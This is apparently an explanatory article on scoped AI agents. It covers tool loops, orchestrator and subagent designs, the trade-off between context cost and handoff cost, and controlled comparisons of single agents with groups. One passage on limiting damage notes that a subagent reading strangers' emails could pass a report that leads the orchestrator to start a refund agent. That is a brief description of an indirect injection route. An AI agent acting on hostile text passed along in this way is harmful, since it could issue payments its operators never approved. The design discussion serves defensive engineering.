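# Scoped AI agents: how language models are given limited roles and combined into larger systems

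## What a scoped agent is and how it differs from one general model

A scoped agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and information restricted to one kind of task. One scoped agent might only look up orders for an online shop. Another might read program code and report faults but be unable to change any files. Developers combine such agents into larger systems, where each does part of a job that a single general agent could also attempt. Common uses include customer support, programming and online research.

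### Models, tools and the loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. It reads and writes in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next output. It usually begins with the system prompt, the instructions that a developer writes and that stay in place whatever the user types. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it has to resend any earlier text that should affect the output.

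On its own, a model only produces text. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a search, a file edit or a payment. The developer describes each tool in the model's context, giving its name, purpose and the values it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the function.

The agent loop joins these parts:

1. The software assembles a context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request.
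2. The model produces either a tool call or a final answer.
3. After a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds both the call and its result to the context.
4. The software sends the longer context back to the model, which chooses again.
5. The loop stops at an exit condition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the usual ones: a reply that contains no tool call, a designated final output, an error, or a maximum number of turns.

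The software developer Simon Willison once gathered 211 competing definitions of "agent" from his readers. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (LLM stands for large language model). *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its tools at every step, such as the output of a program it has just run, to judge its progress. Each tool result also makes the context longer, and a long context can make the model less reliable, a loss known as context cost.

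### What scoping restricts

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the loop into symbols. They define agent $i$ as a tuple of four parts, $(\Phi_i, \mathcal{A}_i, M_i, \pi_i)$:

- $\Phi_i$ is the reasoning policy, in practice the language model.
- $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of allowed actions. Each action is a call $\text{ToolCall}(t, \theta)$, where $t$ is a tool on the agent's list and $\theta$ is a valid setting of that tool's parameters.
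- $M_i$ is the agent's memory.
- $\pi_i$ is the decision function, a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action. The language model carries it out.

One turn of the loop is then

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}), \qquad o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad h_{i,t+1} = h_{i,t} \oplus (\alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t}).$$

An agent's history begins with the task specification. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on this history, the environment returns an observation, and the software adds both to the history. For example, if the agent searches a folder for "pandas" and the environment returns "Found 5 files", the agent's next choice depends on both the search and its result. Once the history exceeds the model's maximum length, the software removes some of it.

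Instructions have no separate symbol in this notation because they are text in the starting history $h_{i,0}$, which the model may or may not follow. Tools fix the set $\mathcal{A}_i$ of possible actions, so an agent without a payment tool has no payment among its actions, however the request is worded. A developer can also put the restriction inside a tool, through $\theta$. For example, a refund function might accept only amounts under 50 dollars. An agent's information is what its history contains at the start and what can enter it later. A developer restricts it by leaving the rest of the conversation out of $h_{i,0}$ and by withholding tools, since an agent with no access to the customer database will never receive an observation from it.

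In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a short text file can define a scoped agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* shows a code reviewer whose file has a name, a description of when to use it, a tool list of "Read, Glob, Grep" and a two-sentence system prompt. With those tools, the reviewer can open and search files but not change them. It works in its own context, separate from the main conversation, and sends back only its report.

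### A general model in a narrow role

Scoping does not change $\Phi_i$. Two agents with different jobs often use the same general model with different configurations, and the configuration narrows each agent's role. In Claude Code, for example, a developer-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, describes an agent as a "heavily instructed and externally choreographed gateway" to a generalist model, in which prompts and context management restrict the model to a small part of its skills.

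The rest of those skills remain, as *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers used only system prompts to turn each of 20 downloadable models into 21 purpose-specific agents. Each prompt set out a role, the requests to accept and refuse, and a stock reply for anything out of scope. The researchers then asked the agents off-topic multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test, all of which the agents should have refused. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.3% of them, Llama-3.3 (70B) 69.7%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1 (8B) only 25.5%. Three of the more capable models failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of these plain off-topic questions.

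Newer models may well refuse more often. But even the 99.3% figure applies only under a certain prompt, and the same model answers the questions without it.

A model can also be narrow in itself, because it is small or because its developers have fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of one task). The Nvidia paper argues for using small, fine-tuned models in agents. It counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device at a useful speed, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper argues that if an agent uses only some of a large model's abilities, a small model fine-tuned for those abilities should be enough, and that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one of 70 to 175 billion. The main objection, which the paper also presents, is that larger models of the same generation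 understand language better even on narrow tasks, so a small fine-tuned model could fail on an oddly phrased request. The paper does not test its position on working agents, and Nvidia publishes some of the small models it cites as evidence.

A general model in a narrow role still has its other abilities, and an unexpected message can lead it to use them. A small model that never learned chemistry will not answer a chemistry question well under any prompt, but it may also misread a request that is clearly part of its job.

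Developers can combine scoped agents into larger systems. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small models specialized roles under one coordinating agent. They found that the group could outperform much larger single models on tasks that rely heavily on tools, even when the larger models had the tools too. Performance depended mainly on the coordinating agent's capacity and much less on the specialists'. A weak model therefore seems to do less harm as a specialist than as the coordinator.

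### Workflows, single agents and several agents

Plenty of systems built on language models contain no agent at all. Anthropic reserves the word "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths". A program might call a model to write an advertisement, check the length of the result, and call the model again to translate it. The model fills in each step but cannot add one or change the order. An agent chooses its own steps, which suits work such as repairing a program, where nobody knows in advance how many files need changing. Workflows are more predictable, and agents cope better with the unforeseen. The two also mix, since a step in a workflow can itself be an agent. (The word is slippery: OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps toward a user's goal, including the steps that an agent chooses.)

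The number of agents is a separate matter. Kim and colleagues define an agent system as $S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$. $A$ is the set of agents, and $E$ is the environment they share. $C$ specifies which agents can send messages to which. $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy, which covers how the system combines results, whether one agent can overrule another, and when the work stops. If $A$ has one member, the system is a single agent, no matter how many tools it has. An agent that drafts an answer and then criticizes the draft in the same history is still one agent. Ten agents running on the same model count as separate agents because each has its own loop and history.

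A single general agent holds the whole task, all the tools and the full history in one context, so every step can draw on everything before it. With several agents, information about one agent's work has to be sent to another in a message, usually in shortened form. Commonly, an agent called an orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. Agents can also pass work directly to one another. In either case, the agents share an environment, so two agents with no information about each other can still overwrite the same file.

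Such groups are older than language models. Researchers in distributed AI built them decades ago, including "blackboard" systems, in which specialist programs posted partial results to a common store. Kim and colleagues note that these systems relied on structured messages, so they carry over poorly to agents that exchange ordinary prose. In 2023 and 2024, projects such as MetaGPT and ChatDev revived the idea by giving copies of a language model the job titles of a software company and having them talk to one another.

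### One support request, handled two ways

Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "My order #12345 isn't working." A good reply needs an order lookup and a technical diagnosis. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* uses this example, with illustrative rather than measured token counts.

A single general agent starts with a system prompt that covers orders, refunds and technical faults, and with tools for all of them. On its first turn, the model calls the order lookup. The software returns the full record, including past purchases and shipping details, which adds more than 2,000 tokens to the context. On the second turn, the model searches the troubleshooting articles for that product. On the third, it reads the results and writes to the customer. The order record stays in the context because the software resends the whole history at every turn. Most of the record is irrelevant to the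 fault, but some of it might be useful. For example, if the customer bought a charger of the wrong voltage last month, that fact is still in the context when the model reads the article on power failures.

The same request takes more steps with an orchestrator, whose tools do little more than start the two subagents. The orchestrator first asks the order subagent for the essential details of order 12345. That subagent calls the lookup, receives the 2,000 tokens in its own context, and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens with the product, the status and the date. The orchestrator passes the product name and the complaint to the diagnosis subagent, which searches the articles and reports a probable cause and a remedy. The orchestrator then writes the reply.

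| | Single general agent | Orchestrator | Order subagent | Diagnosis subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Handle any support request | Divide the request, combine the answers | Report the essentials of one order | Find the likely cause of a fault |
| Tools | Order lookup, article search, refunds | Start either subagent | Order lookup | Article search |
| Information | Everything so far | The customer's message and two short reports | The order number and the full record | The product name and the complaint |

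In the second version, the order subagent probably left out the charger because it had no information about power failures, and the diagnosis subagent never received the record. Dividing a task between agents can lose relevant details in this way when one agent hands its results to another.

Other designs for the same case give the model more or less control. In Anthropic's sample code, an ordinary function decides whether the message calls for an order lookup, which makes that part a workflow. In OpenAI's guide, a triage agent transfers the conversation to either an order agent or a technical agent. The order agent can track orders and start refunds, while the technical agent's only tool searches a knowledge base. The transfer goes one way, so a customer with both an order question and a technical problem would need a second transfer.

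### What developers hope to gain

The vendors' guides base their case for scoping mostly on experience with customers, with few published measurements. The first argument is that scoping shortens the context. Anthropic holds that irrelevant material lowers the quality of a model's answers, and that a subagent keeps such material away from the agent reasoning about the problem. The support example shows how much text a subagent can keep out, but only a test could show whether the diagnosis improves as a result.

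Another aim is to let several subagents work in parallel, such as by searching different sources at the same time. Anthropic presents the benefit as thoroughness more than speed, because the extra computation often makes the whole run longer. The support request does not benefit from parallel work, because the diagnosis cannot begin until the product is known.

Developers also expect scoped agents to choose the wrong tool less often, though they disagree about what causes these errors. Anthropic attributes them to the number of tools and says that agents with 20 or more often struggle to pick the right one. OpenAI attributes them mostly to overlap between tools, and says that some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools while others fail with fewer than 10 similar ones. If OpenAI is right, clearer tool names and descriptions may fix the problem without a second agent, and its guide recommends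 trying them first.

Lower cost is the most doubtful of the claims. Anthropic's documentation lists the option of running a subagent on a cheaper model among the benefits. But in Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. If all those tokens went to a model at a fifth of the price, the total cost would be 60% to 200% of the single agent's.

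Scoping should also reduce the damage an agent can do. For instance, the subagent that explores files in Claude Code has no access to the tools for writing and editing them. This benefit comes from removing tools, so a single agent without a refund tool cannot issue refunds either. Dividing the work among agents lets the system keep the refund tool while withholding it from the agent that reads strangers' emails. This protection is weaker if that agent's report can lead the orchestrator to start the refund agent.

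The last hoped-for benefit is easier auditing, since a fault should be easier to locate when each agent has one job and a short record. The Nvidia paper calls modular systems "faster to debug" but doesn't measure this. Anthropic says every added agent is another potential point of failure and another set of prompts to maintain, and OpenAI says a single agent keeps evaluation and maintenance simpler. Both companies advise starting with one agent. They charge by the token, so this advice runs against their immediate interest and deserves some weight.

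## Estimating whether dividing a task will pay

There is also a theoretical argument for starting with one agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a group that spends the same total number of tokens on reasoning, assuming the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. Real models fall short of that, usually by more as the context grows, so a group can do better on a long enough task even though every handoff loses some information. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula for how long the task must be.

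### The argument from information theory

Call the correct answer $Y$, the single agent's full context $C$, and the messages that agents in a group would send one another $M$. The argument has four steps:

1. The agents write their messages from what is in the context, so $M$ is a function of $C$, perhaps with some randomness. To anyone who already has $C$, the messages reveal nothing more about $Y$.
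2. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, covers this situation. It states that $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Rewriting a text can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.
3. Equivalently, $H(Y \mid M) \ge H(Y \mid C)$. At least as much uncertainty about the answer remains after reading the messages as after reading the full context.
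4. Now take any method of answering from the messages. An agent with the full context could write the same messages to itself and apply the same method, and it would be wrong exactly as often. So the lowest error rate achievable from $C$ is no higher than the lowest achievable from $M$, or $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$.

In the support request described earlier, the order subagent could leave the wrong-voltage charger out of its summary, but no summary could correctly report a purchase missing from the record.

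The argument assumes that the single agent has all the evidence the group has. If subagents run searches that the single agent does not, their messages can contain facts that are not in $C$, so both systems should have the same tools in a fair comparison.

A bigger problem is that $P_e$ describes the best possible reader, which a language model is not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same evidence, and notes that the result does not settle which real system performs better with the same number of tokens. A limited model can improve by working longer on text it already has, and exchanging messages is one way to do that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message that contains the sender's full plans but is useless to a reader who cannot break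 the cipher. Decrypting the message adds no information in the standard sense, but it makes the information usable, so the inequality fails for readers with limited computing power. A subagent that picks three relevant lines out of a long error log may help an orchestrator in a similar way.

### When the agent uses its context badly

Tran and Kiela also discuss this case, writing $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ for the context that the model can effectively use at degradation level $\alpha$. The theorem still guarantees that $C$ is at least as informative as $M$, but this guarantee doesn't extend to $\tilde{C}_\alpha$. Well-made messages may therefore carry more information about the answer than the single agent can extract from its context.

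To test this, they damaged the text given to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions that require four linked facts. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent led. At 70%, a sequence of agents did better. Deleting tokens produced no lasting reversal, and with irrelevant sentences added, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. So extra length alone did not favor the group in this test. It gained when corrupted text made the relevant part hard to pick out. (On undamaged questions, the single agent matched or beat the groups at every thinking budget but the smallest.)

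Random corruption is a crude substitute for the old tool results that fill the context in a real run. Developers also can't use the experiment to calculate where the reversal will occur on a new task.

### Context cost against handoff cost

Anchan and Sen model a task as a chain of $L$ steps, each of them one call to a language model. A step fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$ when the context holds $c$ tokens. They assume that steps fail independently and that the task succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. To turn the product into a sum, they use log-loss:

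$$g(c) = -\ln(1 - \varepsilon(c)).$$

For example, steps that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 have log-losses of 0.105 and 0.223. These add up to 0.329, and $e^{-0.329}$ is 0.72, the chance that both succeed. For small failure rates, log-loss is nearly the same as the failure rate, so a log-loss of 0.02 means a failure rate of about 2%.

Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The values are plausible guesses, not measurements.

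| Symbol | Meaning | Ledger example |
|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | Length of the task statement | 1,000 tokens |
| $k$ | Context growth, the tokens that each step adds | 400 tokens |
| $s$ | Length of the summary given to a new agent | 300 tokens |
| $g(c)$ | Failure curve, the log-loss of a step at context length $c$ | $0.002 + 0.000005c$ |
| $\lambda$ | Slope of the failure curve, if it is a straight line | 0.000005 per token |
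| $h$ | Handoff cost, in log-loss | 0.02 |

A single agent keeps its whole history, so its context at step $t$ is $c_0 + kt$ tokens, where $c_0$ is the length of the task statement and $k$ is the number of tokens added per step. A new agent starts with the task statement and a summary of $s$ tokens, so its context at its first step is only $c_0 + s + k$ tokens. Anchan and Sen call the single agent's extra log-loss at step $t$ the "attention tax". Their "handoff tax" is the extra log-loss from working with a summary instead of the full history, after correcting for the difference in length.

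Suppose a new agent takes over after every step. On a straight failure curve, the single agent's context cost at step $t$ is $\lambda(k(t-1) - s)$. Adding this up from step 2 to step $L$ and subtracting $L-1$ handoffs gives the advantage of dividing:

$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right).$$

The total context cost grows with the square of the task's length, while the total handoff cost grows only in proportion to it. Dividing therefore wins from a certain length onward, the crossover depth:

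$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

or 2 if the formula gives less. The half brackets mean rounding down.

An agent need not hand off after every step, though. If each agent takes $m$ steps, its growing context costs about $\lambda k m/2$ per step, and its share of the handoff is $h/m$ per step. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which on a long task gives

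$$m^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}.$$

### The ledger example worked through

In the example, $\lambda k$ is 0.002 and $\lambda s$ is 0.0015. The crossover formula gives $2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5$, so $L^*$ is 22. One agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and from 22 onward a chain of agents that each handle one transaction does better. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth.

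The best number of transactions per agent is $\sqrt{0.04/0.002}$, or about 4.5, so handing off after every transaction is wasteful. The model's equations give these chances of getting a whole ledger right:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent after every transaction | New agent after every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88.0% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

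With five transactions per agent, dividing the task starts to help at 8 transactions, so the crossover at 22 applies only to a system that hands off after every transaction. The gain at a crossover is also tiny, and half a percentage point would not justify building and maintaining a second agent.

A higher handoff penalty $h$ favors longer stretches of work. At $h = 0.05$, the crossover formula gives 51.5, so the crossover moves to 52 transactions, and the best stretch per agent rises to about 7. A flatter curve also delays the crossover. If the slope were halved, with $h$ still at 0.02, the crossover would be at 42 transactions.

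If the failure curve is flat, $\lambda$ is zero and a shorter context has no benefit. Each handoff then adds loss without any gain, so one agent should do the whole job, however long it is. Adding up the losses therefore leads to Tran and Kiela's conclusion. Anchan and Sen argue that much of the dispute over multi-agent systems comes from assuming different failure curves.

Real curves are rarely straight. If a curve levels off, giving each step its own agent never helps when the curve's total rise above a new agent's starting point is less than $h$. Giving each agent several steps may still help, because the agent incurs $h$ only once but can benefit from a shorter context on many steps. If a curve stays flat up to some length and then climbs, each agent should take as many steps as fit before the climb.

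These formulas also apply to a single agent that writes itself a summary, clears its context and continues, because it has the same two overheads. The calculation is therefore about when to start with a clean context. Giving agents separate tools or permissions is a different reason to divide a task.

### A test on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small downloadable language model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. Each ledger had deposits, withdrawals, fees, holds, releases and reversals. A release or reversal referred to an earlier transaction only by its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its history or in the note from the previous agent. They padded each transaction to about 400 tokens with administrative filler. At each of three ledger lengths, they gave the same 100 ledgers to a single agent and to a chain of agents that each handled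 five transactions.

The failure curve uses 17,000 steps from the single agent's runs. The researchers graded each step on whether it changed the balance by the right amount, even if the balance was already wrong, so that one mistake wouldn't be counted many times.

| Context length (tokens) | Steps that failed |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2.7% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 7.1% |
| 13,000 to 16,000 | 18.5% |
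| 20,000 to 25,000 | 29.4% |
| 30,000 to 36,000 | 59.8% |
| 36,000 to 45,000 | 70.7% |

Part of the rise came from the limit of 512 tokens per step. The single agent reasoned at greater length as its context filled, and 5.1% of its calls hit the limit, compared with 0.13% for the chain. The curve is still steep when those calls are excluded. Fees also distorted the curve, because a fee is a percentage of the balance and is wrong whenever the balance is already wrong. The researchers left fees out of the prediction.

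The researchers measured the handoff cost on another 100 ledgers. An agent processed twelve transactions, and the researchers then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a new agent that had a note. Leaving out fees, 5.2% of steps failed with the full history and 2.0% with a note of the length used in the main test. The new agent did better, but it also had a much shorter context. After correcting for that with the failure curve and adding a small amount for notes that failed to carry the balance forward, the researchers put the handoff cost at 0.036. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so 100 ledgers were too few to establish whether the handoff did any harm. The best stretch is 4.8 transactions per agent at the central estimate and nearly 11 at the top of the interval.

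They used these measurements to predict a crossover at 10 transactions and the following success rates. A ledger counted as correct if every transaction except fees was right and every note carried the balance forward.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
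| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain did better than the single agent at all three ledger lengths, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the measured result. The chain also did better when only the final balance counted, by 64% to 49% on the shortest ledgers. Its results are the better test of the predictions, because the single agent's predictions were derived from the same runs they describe. The researchers settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs were complete, which makes the close match somewhat less impressive.

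Token use also depended on the length of the ledger. With 20 transactions, the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in notes. With 100, the two generated about the same number, but the single agent reread its growing history at each step and so processed 2 million input tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the chain.

The evidence covers one small model on two tasks, counting the pilot described below. No run was shorter than the predicted crossover, so the experiment did not test whether a single agent wins on shorter tasks, as the formula predicts. The crossover is also uncertain, with a range of 6 to 27 transactions, so even the 20-transaction ledgers may fall short of it. Ledgers suit handoffs unusually well, because a balance and a short list of open items sum up nearly everything that matters. Dividing the task helped, but on 100 transactions the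 winning system still failed about nine times in ten, which makes it too unreliable for real accounts.

### What decays first may be an instruction

Before the ledger test, Anchan and Sen ran a pilot in which the same answers produced two very different curves. They gave the same model 100 arithmetic word problems, twice each, at five context lengths, with irrelevant prose before the question. The prompt began with an instruction to end with the answer on a line in a set format.

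| Context length (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

Arithmetic was as accurate at 63,000 tokens as at 107, but compliance with the format instruction was worse. At the longest context, 51 answers lacked the required answer line, though 47 of them still gave the correct number. A program that reads only that line would have rejected all 51.

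So a failure curve depends on what counts as a failure. A developer who saw only the rejected answers might conclude that the model could no longer do the sums, and divide the task. Repeating the instruction next to the question would take less work, though the researchers did not test it. The arithmetic may have stayed accurate because the filler was irrelevant to the problem, whereas every ledger balance depends on what came before.

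### How steep the curve is for newer models

Results from a small model at low effort are weak evidence about the best current models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on a test of retrieving one of eight similar items from texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Astra's retrieval accuracy falls only slightly as texts get longer, so a developer whose task requires little besides retrieval has little accuracy to gain by dividing it into shorter contexts.

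Other tasks and models show larger losses. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. A model's average score over lengths up to 1 million tokens was, on average, 24.3% lower than its average over lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. (Models that could not accept the longest inputs received shortened ones, which lowered their scores.) The fall also depended on the skill. GPT-5.2's retrieval score dropped from 88 to 47, but it scored 98 at a million tokens on learning from examples in the context. A developer therefore can't use a leaderboard to estimate how much performance will fall with input length unless the test resembles the job.

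The decline can also begin early. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options, all lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens on a set of long documents. In a separate test, all three made least use of evidence in the middle of the context. On questions about documents, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median fall of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models, though one model showed no fall.

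Most of these tests ask a model a single question, while an agent has to act many times. *Beyond Memory* (2026) tested agents built on three models and found that success generally declined as descriptions of the environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. An agent that kept an updated record of the current situation and the outstanding requirements held roughly steady from 96,000 tokens on. At 256,000 tokens, it beat the best alternative by 11 to 16 points. Better record-keeping within one agent may therefore provide much of the benefit a developer hopes to get from using several.

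Larger context limits should also weaken the case for dividing a task. In the simulations of *OrchBench* (2026), the average quality advantage of several agents over one shrank from 0.302 to 0.007 as the context limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the higher limit, the group scored lower than the single agent in 82% of cases. It kept a clear advantage only on problems with 100 subtasks, where the single agent still had to compress its history repeatedly.

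### Evidence that handoffs can cost more than they save

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, disputes that long contexts cause the decline at all. Nine models carried out the same operations on three synthetic tasks, including a ledger, in three ways: one operation per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all in a single prompt. Success fell fastest with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline and that cutting the context makes it worse.

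If that held generally, new agents would not help. But the models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and no task in this comparison went beyond 32 steps. Anchan and Sen's failure curve cannot separate the two explanations, because step number and context length rise together in a single agent's run. Their chain of agents offers some evidence that a clean context restores accuracy late in a task. These agents worked through the same ledgers, up to the hundredth transaction, and apart from fees they failed on only 3.3% to 3.4% of steps, close to the single agent's rate early in a ledger. The shortened histories in Mittal's test may have dropped something the models needed, in which case the result would reflect information lost in the handoff.

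This drawback was also substantial in other experiments. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents repeatedly replaced their context with a compressed version. The shorter that version had to be, the worse they did, even though they could look up the lost information again.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) considers a different question, how many of the facts that agents find survive into the final answer, and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose an agent with $b$ findings in its context keeps each with probability $C b^{-\delta}$, where $C$ is the chance of keeping a lone finding. One agent with $N$ findings then keeps $C N^{1-\delta}$ of them on average. In a hierarchy with $d$ levels of summarizing, each agent handles fewer findings, but the losses multiply, and the average total is $C^d N^{1-\delta}$. The repeated losses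 cancel the benefit of smaller contexts, and each extra level multiplies the total by another factor of $C$.

From records of 600 research runs, He estimates $C$ at 0.571. Subagents also misunderstand about one in sixteen instructions, so a two-level system keeps 53.6% of what one agent would. This probably overstates the loss, because He counted a search result as lost if the agent did not mention it on its next turn, even if the result was useless. A two-level system can still be more cost-effective, since a single agent's cost grows faster than its number of findings. He estimates that, at equal spending, the two-level system overtakes the single agent at 403 findings.

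The two models give different results because they describe different work. In Anchan and Sen's chain, each agent has to pass a small amount of information intact to the next, which it can do with a good note. In He's hierarchy, each summary has limited space for hundreds of separate facts. Bookkeeping looks more like the chain, and a literature survey more like the hierarchy.

Existing systems do not appear to make this calculation. A study of 7,244 sessions with two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, found that the agent started a subagent in 7.8% of them. It usually did so early in the session, and was no more likely to do so as its context filled up.

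### Measuring the two costs on one's own task

The ledger experiment took 40,600 model calls, about ten dollars and 27 minutes. A larger model would cost more, but a similar test is within reach of most teams that can check individual steps automatically. It could go as follows:

1. **Decide what counts as a failed step.** Grade each step on its own contribution, so that one early mistake does not make every later step look wrong. Record wrong content and wrong format separately.
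2. **Measure the failure curve.** Run a single agent on around 100 real cases and log the context length and result of every step. Group the steps by length and convert each group's failure rate to log-loss. If the curve is flat, context length gives no reason to divide. If only the format decays, repeat the instruction near the end of the context and measure again.
3. **Read off the other quantities.** The average number of tokens that each step adds is $k$, and the slope of the curve over the lengths that the task actually reaches is $\lambda$. Choose a summary length $s$.
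4. **Measure the handoff cost in pairs.** Stop some runs partway and save the state of the environment. Continue each run twice from that point, once with the full history and once with a new agent and a summary. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When to Forget*, use a similar design to compare keeping, compressing and removing parts of an agent's history, with matched environment states and random seeds. Add up the log-loss over the next several steps in each version. The handoff cost is the new agent's total minus the other's, plus the context cost that the new agent avoided according to the failure curve.
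5. **Read the summaries.** In a training run described in *T1* (2026), a wrong length setting made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, and the agents continued with a fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. A fault like this would show up as a huge handoff cost, when the remedy is to correct a setting. What a good summary contains is a matter for the design of the handoff.
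6. **Repeat the runs.** *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that as compression tightened, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts fell faster than the share they solved at least once. A single lucky run can hide the damage. Since 100 pairs left Anchan and Sen with a very wide interval, expect to need several hundred.
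7. **Calculate, then check.** Put the numbers into the two formulas, using both ends of the interval for $h$. If the curve is clearly not straight, add up the log-losses step by step instead. When the usual task is shorter than the crossover or close to it, keep one agent. When it is much longer, build the divided system with about $m^*$ steps per agent and run both versions on the same cases, including some short ones on which the single agent should win.

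## Controlled comparisons of one agent with several

Many early tests of multi-agent systems let a group of agents use more tokens than the single agent. A model often does better when it reasons for longer or tries a question several times, so it was unclear from these tests whether dividing the work had helped. More recent comparisons hold the model and the tools fixed, and sometimes the token budget too. In these comparisons, the group's advantage shrinks or disappears on most tasks, but it stays large on some tasks that split into independent parts.

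### What extra tokens can buy

The best-known result in favor of groups comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. It describes a lead agent that starts subagents to search the web in parallel. On an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. Anthropic reported only this relative gain and not the underlying scores, so the rise could have been from 40% to 76% or from 5% to 9.5%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found them by dividing the search among subagents, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

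Anthropic also reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which implies that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their heavier token use. But it reports no test of a single agent with a matching number of tokens, so the 90.2% figure combines the effects of dividing the work and using more tokens.

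Anthropic argues that agents with separate contexts can together make use of more tokens than one agent can. That matters to a customer who wants the best available answer and will pay for it. For a developer with a fixed budget, the relevant test compares one agent with several at the same total spending.

Anthropic later put the overhead at 3 to 10 times a single agent's tokens. The extra tokens go to background that several agents each need, messages between agents, and summaries at each handoff. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, note that published comparisons rarely controlled for the number of model calls, retries or total cost. Anchan and Sen find the same problem in a proof that groups of agents gain more as tasks get longer. The proof allows the group several calls at every step without equalizing the budgets.

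### Questions that one agent can answer alone

Tran and Kiela gave both sides the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model spends on intermediate reasoning before it answers. The questions required several linked facts, and the test did not cover tool use. The researchers compared a single agent with five kinds of group:

- In a sequence, a planner splits the question into steps, and workers carry them out in order.
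- With parallel subtasks, workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- With parallel roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all receive the whole question.
- In a debate, two agents answer and then criticize each other.
- In an ensemble, several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

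| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequence | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
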